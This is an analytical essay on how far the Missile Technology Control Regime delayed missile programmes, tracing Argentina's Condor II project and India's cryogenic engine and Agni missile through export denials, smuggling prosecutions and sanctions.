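The Falklands War of 1982 made the generals more ambitious. France stopped arms deliveries at the start of the war, leaving Argentina with five Exocet anti-ship missiles. The Air Force also struggled to fight more than 400 miles out to sea. After Argentina surrendered, about 50 Air Force veterans spent 70 days drawing up a ten-year plan that included a much larger missile, the Condor II, meant to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. It could have reached the Falklands from the mainland, since the nearest Argentine air base is about 650 km away.

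The contracts that Argentina signed in 1984 involved far too much money and hardware for a bluff, but two retired brigadiers told Blinder that the missile was partly one. One said the Air Force hinted at a nuclear warhead to force Britain to spend heavily on defending the islands. With 450 kg of ordinary explosive, he said, a missile costing over $4 million would only have dug a small crater. Both men were speaking nearly thirty years later and had reasons to play the project down.

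### Iraqi money and a secret decree

Iraq was at war with Iran and wanted a missile that could reach Tehran or Tel Aviv. It agreed to join the project in 1984 on condition that the new missile had at least five times the Condor I's range. The Iraqis suggested using Egypt as a go-between, because American and British officials would watch Egyptian purchases less closely. In October 1984 an Egyptian delegation signed an agreement in Buenos Aires for a project worth $3.2 billion. Egypt and Iraq would each get 200 missiles and a factory to make more. Iraq was to pay just over three-quarters of the cost.

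By then Argentina had an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, whose government continued the generals' project. Scott Tollefson, who wrote a 1993 study of the programme's demise, thinks the civilians valued it as a way to attract Western European technology. On 9 April 1985 Alfonsín signed a secret decree that approved both Condors as part of the "Satellite Plan" and committed Argentina to deliver 44 rocket motors and four test motors to Egypt.

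Argentina delivered far fewer motors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology lists 12 shipped between 1985 and 1988, while *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, a September 1993 Los Angeles Times article, reports that the defence minister acknowledged 14. United Nations inspectors found two of the Argentine motors in Iraq in 1993.

Domingo Cavallo, a minister who later campaigned against the missile, said it had never really been an Argentine project. He said foreigners gave Argentina technology in exchange for using its territory to do business with Iraq. Cavallo was attacking the previous government when he said this, but the list of suppliers partly supports his claim.

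### Who supplied what

More than 150 engineers and 20 firms from Western Europe worked on the Condor II. The table combines the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of their roles with an internal Consen document from June 1987, and adds the year each firm's government joined the MTCR.

| Firm | Country | Contribution | Government joined the MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consen | Switzerland | Technical management | 1992 |
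| MBB | West Germany | Guidance systems, integration and simulation | 1987 |
| SNIA-BPD | Italy | Motors and solid propellant | 1987 |
| Sagem | France | Inertial navigation | 1987 |
| MAN | West Germany | Mobile launchers | 1987 |
| Bofors | Sweden | Listed as a contractor, role not stated | 1991 |
| Honeywell | United States | A 1984 study of fuel-air explosive warheads | 1987 |

Argentina's main contribution was the solid motor, which it made at Falda del Carmen, a secret plant near the city of Córdoba. The plant had 45 buildings, many underground, and cost about $300 million. An engineer who worked there told Blinder that the plant filled motor cases one metre wide and four metres long with about 3.8 tonnes of propellant each. Technicians successfully tested the first prototypes of the Condor II motor in early 1988, and by April 1990 Argentina had reportedly built five prototype missiles.

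Even this part of the work depended on foreigners. Bowas, a German-Austrian company, won the contract for the plant. A German managed it until 1990, and about 150 German, French and Italian scientists arrived to work there in early 1986. The large mixers for blending propellant were American, and SNIA's parent company had legally sold three of them to Argentina in 1983. The MTCR Annex now controls mixers of this kind, but Argentina bought its own four years before the regime began.

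The second stage was less advanced. Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst, said in 2000 that the designers had first planned a liquid-fuelled stage based on an engine from Ariane, the European satellite launcher. They switched to a solid-fuelled design, which added considerably to the cost and schedule. A solid motor can't be turned off the way a liquid engine can, so they also needed a way to cut its thrust when the missile reached exactly the right speed. They would have had to design or buy this mechanism and then test it in flight, and they never got that far.

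### Supplies after April 1987

Western governments knew about the Condor well before they announced the MTCR. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, began pressing the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, to stop German firms from helping Argentina. In June 1985 an MBB director told an Argentine brigadier that political pressure prevented the company from continuing, and offered to move the project abroad with a group of MBB's experts. MBB later said it had withdrawn in 1985 (in another statement it said 1986), but admitted carrying out a feasibility study for the missile as late as 1987. The pressure had made the company leave, but many of its engineers kept working on the missile through Consen.

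The regime's announcement on 16 April 1987 did not stop the trade either. In August Alfonsín signed a second secret decree, which let the project continue and accepted the transfer of missile work from abroad to Argentina. That autumn American and British officials said that SNIA-BPD was still supplying technology, in violation of the new rules. At the start of 1988 Consen began sending missile technology through an office in Monaco, where regulation was loose. Bowen blames lax enforcement by several Western European members and notes that Swedish and Swiss suppliers were outside the regime.

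Enforcement became more serious in 1988. Italian officials found four stabilising fins for the missile, and their government destroyed them under American pressure. In October, American officials blocked an export of propellant mixers to Iraq. But the US government was not consistent. In April it had resumed technology exports to SNIA-BPD after Italy responded to its complaints, and during debt talks with Argentina in September it seemed reluctant to press the country about the missile.

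A criminal case probably damaged the program more than any other action. In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials for the Condor II. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds (198 kg) of MX-4926, a heat-resistant carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. In September 1989 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the prosecutors that without Helmy's smuggling, completion of the missile was "doubtful". The agency was writing to support the prosecution, so it may have stressed his importance for that reason.

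Owen Sirrs, who wrote a history of Egypt's missile programmes, thinks this prosecution more or less destroyed the Condor's supply network, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The network did break up soon afterwards. In 1989, West German customs officers raided MBB in April, Consen filed for bankruptcy in June, and Italian police detained nine former SNIA employees in July. But in April 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency still said the missile projects in Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were highly dependent on Western technology from the Consen companies, so the network may have survived in some form for nearly two years after the indictment.

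The nine Italians went free in November 1992. According to a letter from an Italian official, a court dropped the charges because the sales took place before Italy passed a law on exports of arms and military technology. Italy was a founding member of the MTCR, but during the Condor's most important years it had no law it could use to punish these men.

The suppliers also faced violence. In May 1988 a bomb destroyed the car of a Consen director, and later that year another exploded in front of a truck that was due to carry German and Italian technicians to the missile plant in Egypt. A pro-Iranian group claimed responsibility for the first attack, though the press suspected Israeli agents. By November 1990 the former MBB specialists had retired, which The Independent attributed to a mixture of bad publicity, government pressure and threats to their safety.

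### The partners and the money leave

In 1988 Egypt had threatened to stop paying because Consen was behind schedule. President Mubarak later dismissed his defence minister, Abu Ghazala, over the smuggling in the Helmy case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview dates the dismissal to 1988, but its chronology puts it in April 1989. In September 1989 a State Department official told Congress that Egypt had left the project. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, in a critical 2007 review of the regime for the Arms Control Association, thinks Egypt left partly because it received about $2 billion a year in American aid and partly because it had made peace with Israel.

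Sources disagree about when Iraq left the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Programs* page on Argentina gives 1988, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 1989. The CIA thought in 1990 that Iraq had kept paying for work in Argentina for about two and a half years after mid-1987, until roughly the end of 1989. It also expected Iraq to be the first of the three partners to produce the missile, in factories that Iraq had been building at home since 1987. Iraq therefore seems to have stopped funding the work in Argentina without giving up the missile.

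Iraq had several reasons to stop, none of which had much to do with export controls. Its war with Iran ended in 1988, oil prices had fallen, and its own missile programme was going well.

Argentina could not replace the money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an estimate by Dinshaw Mistry, who wrote *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone, about twice the price the partners had agreed in 1984. Pentagon specialists later estimated that a fully independent missile industry would cost roughly $1 billion, so the exact figure is doubtful. But even $1 billion would have been hard to find. When Carlos Menem became president on 8 July 1989, prices were rising by 150 per cent a month, and Argentina was $4 billion behind on payments on a foreign debt of $64 billion.

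### A slow cancellation

In April 1989 Menem defended the Condor as a peaceful project, but shortly before taking office he said that Argentina lacked the political capacity and international standing to sustain it. According to Cavallo's memoirs, Menem met the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, that September and learned that Gaddafi had funded his election campaign in return for a promise of talks on buying the missile. When Menem objected that the missile had no guidance system, Gaddafi replied that even an unguided one would do, as long as it worried the Americans. Cavallo says the meeting made Menem more determined to end the programme.

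On 27 September 1989 Menem visited Washington, where President Bush urged him to suspend the project. A Pentagon official told the head of the Argentine Air Force, José Juliá, that Argentina would get no American credits or assistance unless the programme ended. Menem said at a press conference afterwards that he would continue the programme. He apparently ordered the Air Force to drop it in October, but an American intelligence report from December said there were many signs that the project was continuing.

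The government first announced in April 1990 that it had frozen the project, which the defence minister attributed to "a political decision and lack of funds". The following month Juliá assured an American diplomat that the project was dead, and the diplomat replied that it had "died many times". In July Menem dissolved the company that was building and exporting the missile. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, Argentina sent two warships to join the American-led coalition, and the connection with Iraq became much more embarrassing. In September American officials refused to launch a joint satellite until Argentina had clarified its position on the Condor. On 1 October Menem told Bush that the programme was "completely deactivated".

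The Air Force kept resisting. In May 1991 officers prevented American observers from inspecting Falda del Carmen, although Menem had approved the visit. On 28 May Menem signed Decree 995/91, which ordered the "complete and irreversible" cancellation of the project and gave its staff and facilities to a new civilian space agency. A former Air Force chief said Argentina would become a "banana republic" without the missile, and Menem had him placed under house arrest.

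Getting rid of the hardware took two more years. In January 1993 a ship carried 14 engines and either 17 or 30 airframes (reports differ) to Spain, for later destruction in the United States. American officials complained that key parts were missing. In September the Argentine government recovered two electronic guidance systems, three computers and launching equipment that officers had held back, and sent these to Spain too. Argentina joined the MTCR in November 1993. FAS gives the date as 1991, but that was when Argentina promised to follow the rules and applied to join.

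It is unclear whether the Condor II ever flew. One Argentine newspaper reported that a 504 km flight was planned for March 1989, and a Brazilian one later reported a successful test that April. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview mentions a "dummy flight test" in 1988 that revealed serious problems, but also says the programme ended without a single flight test. Its chronology lists a flight of over 160 km in July 1990 but cites a news report from April 1990, so at least the date must be wrong, and the distance would fit the Condor I better. An unnamed senior Air Force officer, Hardin and the Los Angeles Times all say that the Condor II never flew. This seems most likely, especially as Juliá told American officials in September 1989 that Argentina had a motor and an airframe but no guidance system.

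### Testing the explanations against the dates

*Official Notes Success of 1987 Missile Control Regime* (Gomez, 1992), a report by the US government's news service, quotes an unnamed American official who told reporters in September 1992 that the Condor's demise was "directly attributable" to the MTCR, which had severely limited Argentina's access to technology. Robert Walpole, who had followed the Condor as an intelligence analyst at the State Department, told the Senate in 1999 that American efforts and the regime had "put a stop to the program". Officials like these knew more about the programme than outside scholars could, but they were also judging their own government's policy.

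The official's explanation only partly fits the dates. Parts and expertise from member states kept reaching Argentina for at least several months after April 1987, and Argentina already had its propellant plant. Controls tightened in 1988 and had some effect. Italian production of the missile's fins had stalled by the end of that year, and the man in charge of the work then decided to make them at Falda del Carmen instead. This suggests that denying parts to the programme delayed it, but that the engineers could work around the loss of a simple part.

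The exposure of the supplier network fits the timing of the slowdown better. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, which draws partly on a CIA assessment, foreign pressure, the MTCR and technical problems had nearly halted the programme in Argentina and Egypt by July 1989. Prosecutors had charged Helmy the year before, and Consen had just gone bankrupt. The regime probably helped by giving American diplomats an agreed standard to hold Italy and West Germany to. But American investigators had started looking into the smuggling in 1986, before the regime existed, and were enforcing American law.

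The project's money disappeared in the same months as the arrests, and an analyst can't separate the two effects because each contributed to the other. The Defense Intelligence Agency noted that the Consen companies depended on their foreign customers to stay solvent, so a cut in payments would have hurt the supply of technology even without any arrests. Publicity about the smuggling, in turn, made the project riskier for Egypt, which depended on American aid.

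American pressure and inducements help explain why Argentina never restarted the programme. They do not explain the original slowdown, because the programme had almost stopped before Menem took office. Cavallo, who became economy minister in early 1991, concluded that Argentina had to end the Condor to have either good relations with Washington or World Bank help with its debt. The rewards came as Argentina complied. It announced the purchase of 40 American Skyhawk aircraft in May 1992, and in February 1993 it signed an agreement that let it buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. The United States also offered to sponsor Argentina for MTCR membership if it gave up all the sensitive Condor equipment. By then the regime influenced Argentina mainly because Argentina wanted to join it.

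Menem's foreign policy made these offers attractive. Tollefson attributes Menem's turn towards the West partly to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had been an important trading partner. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, seven months after Menem's decree, so only its earlier decline could have contributed to the decision. Relations with Argentina's rivals had also improved. Argentina and Brazil agreed to cooperate on peaceful uses of space in August 1989. Argentina and Britain restored diplomatic relations in February 1990, which made a missile for attacking the Falklands much less useful.

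Most scholars therefore give the regime a smaller role than the officials do. Sidhu, writing for the Arms Control Association, calls the technology embargo a contributing factor and thinks that Argentina's decision "owed at least as much" to domestic politics and better regional security. This is close to Karp's general view that stopping the spread of missiles depends more on political restraint than on technology. Bowen claims more broadly that the regime slowed missile programmes by making them both more expensive and more politically damaging to pursue. The Condor case supports the political part of that claim better than the economic part, since Argentina's economic crisis and the loss of its partners would have made the missile unaffordable anyway.

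Blinder (2024), in *The Press and the Intelligence Community*, agrees that foreign pressure and the economic crisis ended the programme, but criticises the pressure much more strongly. He argues that American intelligence agencies and newspapers presented rocket work in poorer countries as a threat, and that the real aim was to protect a technological monopoly. American governments did have commercial interests in rocketry, but there were also real grounds for concern, because the Condor's customers had ordered 400 missiles and one of those customers was firing missiles at Iranian cities in 1988.

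### Denial or inexperience?

The guidance problem is the most plausible way that export controls could have stopped the missile on technical grounds. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, the project was paralysed in the last three months of 1988 because its engineers could not program the link between the guidance system and the control system. The guidance system works out where the missile should be going, and the control system moves the fins or nozzle to turn it.

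Argentina's guidance problems seem to have come more from inexperience than from a lack of parts. American officials believed that French firms had supplied guidance systems for the missile, and Argentina handed over two electronic guidance systems in 1993. It had at least some of the hardware but could not make it work. The brigadier in charge of research tried to solve the problem using his knowledge of radar aircraft, which suggests that he had nobody who had done this work before.

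But controls and pressure may be why he had nobody. MBB was supposed to handle guidance, integration and simulation, but it withdrew in 1985 or 1986 because of political pressure. A subsidiary working on the project stopped deliveries in mid-1986. Some of MBB's former engineers remained, but without the full resources of a large aerospace company. If MBB had stayed, it might have solved the problem in months. In that case, the failure came more from denying Argentina expertise than from denying it parts, which fits MacKenzie's argument about tacit knowledge. It would not be a clear success for the MTCR, though, because MBB left before the seven governments announced the regime. They had reached an interim agreement by 1985, but the reported pressure on West Germany came from Thatcher and Washington.

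Better hardware might still have helped. A retired brigadier told Blinder that Argentina's guidance equipment was the kind used in airliners, and would not have been accurate enough at 1,000 km for a conventional warhead. According to a 1984 Honeywell memo, the Egyptians wanted an error of 0.1 per cent of the range, or 1 km at full range. That is about thirty times stricter than the MTCR's threshold for controlling guidance sets. Another retired officer told Blinder that Argentina had mastered guidance, but he had not worked on the missile and his account conflicts with most of the others.

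Lack of money then kept the engineers from solving the problem. Juliá told American officials that by September 1989 work on guidance had been at a standstill for several months. We don't know how long the engineers would have needed with a full budget. The programme was late even before the regime began. In August 1985 the CIA judged Argentina to be "years away" from a working ballistic missile, and the programme missed its goal of launching a Condor by the end of that year.

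Argentina's later space programme offers a rough comparison. In December 1998 the government announced a satellite launcher that would fly in 2003, this time as a member of the MTCR and with American approval. The first small test rocket of the Tronador series did not fly until 2007, and in 2008 managers expected its larger successor to fly in 2010. The space agency said it had started from scratch, although researchers told the newspaper Perfil that the project employed engineers who had worked on the Condor. Budgets were small, so the comparison is imperfect, but Argentine rocket projects seem to run years late even when export controls do little to delay them.

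### What one case can prove

Parts kept reaching the Condor programme after the MTCR began in April 1987, so the regime did not end the programme by cutting off its supply. Controls still mattered, because prosecutors, customs officers and diplomats clearly damaged a supply network that the programme could not do without. The case also shows that controls can fail simply because a country lacks the necessary law.

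We cannot tell from this case how much each cause contributed. If Iraq had kept paying and Argentina's economy had been stable, the tighter controls of 1988 might have delayed the program without ending it.

In June 1990, the CIA made an estimate for a similar situation in Iraq, which still had money and was building its own version of the missile. The agency expected Iraq to start production by the early 1990s if foreign help continued, but thought that cutting off the help could delay this to the mid-to-late 1990s. It doubted that anyone could stop Iraq's missile projects altogether. Nobody could test the forecast, because Iraq invaded Kuwait just over a month later, and the war and United Nations inspections ended Iraq's work on the Condor.

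The Condor was also unusually easy to disrupt. It depended on a small group of Western European companies, outside funding and a government that badly needed American goodwill. A country that paid for its own missiles, trained its own engineers and was willing to clash with the United States would have been much harder to stop.

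## India: how long denial delayed particular technologies

India, unlike Argentina, kept its rocket programme going through American sanctions, so we ask how much export controls slowed it down. India's civilian space agency, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), answers to parliament and announces its schedules in advance. For some items, we can therefore date when ISRO looked for a seller, when sellers refused and when India had its own version.

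### What India had learned by 1987

India's space programme began with other countries' rockets. The United States launched a small research rocket from Indian soil in November 1963, and by 1975 American, French, Soviet and British teams had launched more than 350. *India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989) traces what India learned from them. Abdul Kalam, who later designed the Agni missile, trained in the United States for four months in 1963–64 and visited the NASA centres that had designed and were flying the Scout, a small satellite launcher. In 1965 the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission asked NASA what an Indian Scout would cost. NASA replied that the State Department would have to rule on any transfer of the technology, but it sent unclassified design reports. India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, was as long as the Scout and had four similar solid-fuel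 stages.

France licensed its Viking liquid engine to India. About 35 ISRO engineers put in 100 man-years of work on it in France, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. West Germany's space agency tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in its wind tunnel, taught Indian scientists to make carbon-fibre composites, and supplied the documents for a machine that winds fibre into rocket parts. From 1976 it also taught them rocket guidance. By the early 1980s West Germany and India were developing an on-board navigation computer around a Motorola microprocessor. That project was still running in 1989, two years after West Germany helped found the MTCR.

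ISRO's first leaders opposed military uses of the SLV-3 (Mistry 2001, *The Geostrategic Implications of India's Space Program*). But Kalam, who had run the SLV-3 project, moved to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) with about a dozen colleagues to direct the missile programme that the government launched in July 1983. He built the first Agni from the SLV-3's first stage and a liquid-fuelled second stage from the Prithvi, a short-range missile whose engine derives from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The Agni first flew on 22 May 1989 and covered about 1,000 km.

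The Bulletin argues that the Agni's guidance was German too, because the German project and India's own rocket programme reported the same steps with the same type of processor in the same years. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, since India had not described the missile's guidance system.

Baskaran (2000), in *The impact of export controls on indigenous technology development*, concludes that the MTCR came too late to do India serious harm. He thinks controls do most damage while a country is still acquiring its basic skills, and India had passed that point. His argument works well for the Agni but less well for the one major rocket technology that India had not mastered by 1987.

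### The cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen, kept below −253°C, with liquid oxygen, kept below −183°C. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. ISRO wanted one for the upper stage of its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), meant to carry communications satellites of two tonnes or more.

ISRO passed up several chances to start work early on a cryogenic engine. It set up a team of seven to study cryogenics in 1971 and closed the project a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its cryogenic engine technology for 1 crore (10 million) rupees, and ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on the Viking engine. In 1983 a study team delivered 15 volumes on how India could build a cryogenic engine itself, but the first money for a laboratory came only in 1986. Around 1987–88 ISRO decided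 to import the technology instead. It estimated that developing the engine on its own would take about 15 years, and that buying the know-how would cut this to six.

Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed. France now wanted 1,000 crore rupees for technology it had once offered at a thousandth of that price. Frontline reports that the deal collapsed because India's Finance Ministry rejected the price, while Bowen writes that the Bush administration persuaded France not to approve the transfer. Both may be true, but if India had already rejected the deal over its price, American pressure made little difference.

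That left the Soviet Union, whose commercial space agency, Glavkosmos, agreed in January 1991 to supply two finished stages and the technology to make more for 235 crore rupees, about $128 million. Bowen dates the deal to November 1990, but India's prime minister later told parliament that it dated from January 1991. In November 1990, the US Congress had made sanctions mandatory for breaches of the MTCR's rules. An ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, warned his colleagues that sanctions would follow and that the collapsing Soviet Union would give in to the United States. He later told an interviewer that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me", as quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

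Judging by its Indian copy, the engine far exceeded the threshold for Category I. ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* reports that the copy and its two small steering engines produce 73.55 kilonewtons for 720 seconds. That is a total impulse of 53 million newton-seconds, 48 times the threshold.

The United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos in May 1992. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on the International Space Station and permission to launch nine commercial satellites by 2000. The two governments signed agreements on these terms in September 1993. Russia had already told India on 16 July, in a note invoking the contract's force majeure clause, that it could no longer transfer the technology. ISRO's annual report dates the formal suspension to October.

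Russia could still sell finished engines, and under the revised contract India received seven complete stages but no technology. American officials had worried mainly about the know-how, according to a congressional study that Frontline cites. Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010) records a minister telling parliament that India had spent 392 crore rupees on the stages by August 2010. The rise from 235 crore partly reflects the extra stages and a weaker rupee.

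### Twenty years to copy an engine

ISRO began developing its own engine in April 1994, modelled closely on the Russian design. Its chairman had said in July 1993 that an Indian engine would be ready to fly in about four years. The Hindu reported in 2010 that his engineers had privately been saying ten years.

Much of the difficulty was in manufacturing. The engineers took a long time to master vacuum brazing, which joins the parts of the combustion chamber. The turbopump had to push up to 18 kg of propellant a second into the engine while turning at around 40,000 revolutions a minute, with gas at over 500°C driving one end and liquid hydrogen passing through the other. India was buying finished Russian stages throughout these years, but having examples of the engine didn't give it the skill to make one, as MacKenzie's work on tacit knowledge would predict.

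The first test firing of India's cryogenic engine, on 16 February 2000, stopped after 15 seconds because of a helium leak. A year later, the project's director said ISRO would "definitely" have a successful engine in one or two years (*The cryogenic quest*, Frontline, 2001), and the agency planned to fly it in 2003. It flew on 15 April 2010 and failed. That October, ISRO's chairman would not rule out asking Russia for more help (Clark, *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine*, 2010). The Indian stage first worked on 5 January 2014.

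Estimating the delay requires a guess at how long ISRO would have taken with Russian help. The table gives three.

| Assumption about the counterfactual | India's own stage succeeds | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ISRO takes the six years it estimated, from January 1991 | Early 1997 | 17 years |
| ISRO overruns that estimate by a third, as it overran its 15-year estimate for working alone | Late 1998 | 15 years |
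| ISRO takes as long as it needed to fly its version of the French Viking | 2003 | 11 years |

The first estimate relies on a schedule from an agency whose schedules were usually wrong. The third is based on a case in which a supplier shared its technology freely. The government approved the rocket that uses the Viking-derived engine, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), in mid-1982, and it first flew successfully in October 1994. The comparison is imperfect because the engine had to wait for the rest of the rocket, but a cryogenic engine would also have had to wait for the GSLV, which did not fly until 2001.

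A delay of 10 to 15 years therefore seems plausible, with the lower end more likely. ISRO caused some of the delay itself. If it had committed to a home-built engine at the start of 1988 and taken as long to develop it as it actually did, it would have succeeded in late 2007, six years earlier.

The dispute delayed satellite launches much less, and probably set back the GSLV's first flight by a few years at most. ISRO had planned that flight for 1995–96, and it took place on 18 April 2001 with a Russian stage. But the original date was never realistic, because the GSLV reuses much of the PSLV, which first succeeded only in late 1994. Russia's refusal to transfer the technology also left India with more finished stages than the first contract had provided for.

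The Russian stages were heavier than promised, and their engine, which had never flown before, was less efficient than predicted, so the first GSLV carried a 1.5-tonne satellite instead of a 2.5-tonne one. Frontline counts two successes in the six flights that used the Russian stages, and attributes two of the failures to the Russian stage and the other two to Indian boosters.

In 2001, Mistry judged that the sanctions "did not significantly affect ISRO activity", and Baskaran had found only small delays the year before. Both wrote when ISRO still expected an engine within about three years. Their assessment was fairly accurate for launches but far less so for the engine.

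The delay mattered little for missiles. When ISRO aborted a GSLV launch in March 2001, the crew had to drain the cryogenic stage the same night, and they refilled it only hours before the flight in April. An army cannot keep a missile ready to fire if it has to be fuelled this way, and no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. The argument for the controls was that learning to integrate such a stage would also help with long-range missiles, but India had been flying four-stage rockets since 1979 and so had less to learn than a newcomer. The United States may have gained more from Russia's promise, in the same deal, to follow the MTCR's guidelines. Russia joined the regime two years later.

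### Steel, guidance parts and composites for the Agni

After India tested the Prithvi in 1988 and the Agni in 1989, the United States and other suppliers cut off parts that DRDO needed. In 2012, The Hindu listed processor chips, radio-frequency devices, hydraulic controls, carbon fibre and maraging steel among the denied items. DRDO's head, V.K. Saraswat, told the paper, "The list runs into hundreds of components and materials."

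Mistry gives the only general estimate of the delay and added expense. He says India typically took five years to make a denied item itself and spent about 10 per cent more. His examples include maraging steel for motor casings, magnesium plates for the Prithvi and radiation-hardened chips for satellites. He cites a 1997 paper by Baskaran, so the two scholars' agreement that delays were small rests on one body of research. He doesn't make clear what the 10 per cent is a share of.

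The best available figure for the delay in steel is five years. India also worked around the problem. According to NTI's *Defence Research and Development Laboratory*, a defence laboratory developed another very strong steel, as tough as maraging steel, and DRDO used it for the motor casings of the Akash anti-aircraft missile.

The delay to guidance is harder to estimate because the embargo had gaps. In 1988, a year after the regime began, the United States agreed to supply an advanced laser gyroscope for an Indian fighter aircraft, and the Bulletin saw nothing to stop India from using it in missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *India*, a list of foreign suppliers, records British components for the research centre that houses the Agni. In 1998, the Pentagon's specialists rated India's inertial instruments good enough for a basic weapon, but no source gives a date when DRDO stopped needing foreign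 ones.

The controls seem to have barely delayed India's first re-entry heat shield. Indian officials described the Agni's 1989 flight as a test of a "domestically developed heat shield", and by then India had had German training in composites for more than ten years. Rediff's *Why The Americans Were Opposed To Agni* (2025), an interview with a former colleague of Kalam's, suggests that the heat shield was what worried American officials about the missile, in which case they were trying to hold back a technology India already had.

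India took longer to develop better carbon fibre, and it never managed to make one grade. ISRO's main rocket centre imports a high-strength grade called T-800. In February 2006 it hired a government laboratory, which had already developed a lower grade, to make T-800 by September 2007. The partners extended the deadline five times and gave up in July 2019, after spending 40 million rupees. The laboratory told the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2023) that other countries had refused to supply the equipment it needed and that India lacked the expertise to build it. The auditors put more blame on poor planning and a shortage of staff. ISRO could still buy the fibre, so the project was much less urgent.

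The Agni's flight record suggests that politics held the missile back more than missing parts did. It flew in 1989, 1992 and 1994, and the second test failed. The government then froze testing and in December 1996 suspended the programme, saying it had met its aims as a technology demonstration. The government revived the missile after India's nuclear tests in 1998, and the longer-range Agni-2 flew in April 1999. Research had continued during the five-year pause, which is about as long as Mistry says it took to replace a denied part. Some of the delay in making parts may therefore not have delayed the missile.

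### Did denial speed up home production?

Many Indian writers argue that being refused technology made the country stronger. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, accepts that India lost time and money reinventing things it could otherwise have bought, but thinks the effort turned it into a competitive seller of cheap satellite launches. He expects American controls to push China towards making its own chips in the same way. Baskaran also thinks controls gave India an incentive to build its own skills and become harder to pressure.

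The government has used the argument too. One of its official justifications for the missile programme, quoted in Sidhu's review for the Arms Control Association, was "to reduce the vulnerability of major programs" to "embargoes/denial regimes, instituted by advanced countries". Sidhu concludes that the MTCR gave some governments a rationale for missile programmes they might otherwise have shelved, and calls India the best example.

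The dates do not support the strong version of this claim. India began its missile programme in 1983, four years before the regime, and the Prithvi flew ten months after the regime was announced, far too soon to be a result of the controls. The embargo also did not prevent the government from suspending the Agni in 1996, when the controls were in full force, and it was the nuclear tests that led to the missile's revival.

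The cryogenic engine is better evidence for a weaker version of this claim. ISRO had dropped or neglected its own engine whenever it hoped to buy one, a habit that the science journalist Gopal Raj calls an "import culture". It did not fully commit to building one until nine months after Russia backed out. Denial ended the indecision, and India now makes an engine it might otherwise have kept buying. But under the original contract, India would have learned to make the same engine, probably ten years sooner.

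Goswami's example of cheap launches also weakens his argument. India launches foreign satellites commercially on the PSLV, whose second stage uses an engine that France taught India to build. The rocket's commercial success owes a good deal to technology that a supplier agreed to share.

The financial cost of denial is harder to assess. The missile programme's budget was 380 crore rupees at the start and had passed 780 crore by 1994. The budget covered five missiles and more than ten years of inflation, so its growth is a poor measure of what denial cost. If Mistry's 10 per cent is roughly right, replacing foreign parts accounted for a small share of the increase. India probably lost more in the time of engineers who spent years reproducing existing products, and no public budget records that time.

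Alberque and Wright list India's missile programme among those the regime helped to slow or stop. The claim that it slowed the programme is defensible for particular materials in the early 1990s. NTI's *India Missile Overview* now describes the Indian missile industry as "nearly invulnerable" to long-term disruption by export controls, and attributes this to four decades of investment that India needed because it was outside the regime.

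### From target to member

India joined the MTCR in 2016 and kept all its offensive ballistic missiles, although American policy since 1993 had been, according to Bowen, that new members should give theirs up. Chaurasiya (2024) links India's admission to two decades of diplomacy and to its growing self-reliance in weapons and space. By then India also had missiles to export, including the BrahMos cruise missile it developed with Russia. The members therefore had a new reason to admit India, because they hoped to restrain its sales.

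India's longest-range missile is the Agni-V, which has three solid-fuel stages. On 11 March 2024 India tested it for the first time with several warheads that can each strike a different target. Kajal and Udoshi (2024) give its range as up to 5,500 km, and Kumbar (2025) notes that some sources put it at 8,000 km. Even the lower figure would reach northern China, and is about 18 times the range at which the MTCR's strictest controls begin.

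## Comparisons across other countries' programmes

Argentina and India are only two cases, and each was unusual in ways that could explain what happened there. Several scholars have therefore compared missile programmes across many countries. They mostly agree that around 1990 a number of governments cancelled or cut back their long-range missiles, while North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel built better ones. They disagree about how much the MTCR affected either result.

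### How the comparisons choose cases and judge success

Mistry's book *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) is the longest of these studies. Its chapters cover Argentina, Brazil and South Africa; South Korea, Taiwan and the Arab states; Israel, India and Pakistan; and North Korea and Iran. All of these countries had missile or space programmes and worried Western governments. The book has no chapter on Canada or Sweden, which had the technology for an intercontinental missile but never built one. Such a comparison can help explain why some programmes failed, but it is much less useful for explaining why most countries never started one.

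Mistry judges the regime mainly by whether states ended up with the missiles they wanted. By that measure, it did fairly well in its first decade and badly in the following years, when five states tested medium-range missiles. A companion article, *Beyond the MTCR* (Mistry, 2003), argues that the regime may temporarily weaken a government's determination to build a missile but cannot prevent it from eventually doing so. *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) still held that the regime could delay advanced missiles, and proposed adding worldwide bans on intermediate-range missiles and on flight tests, which satellites can detect far more easily than a shipment of parts.

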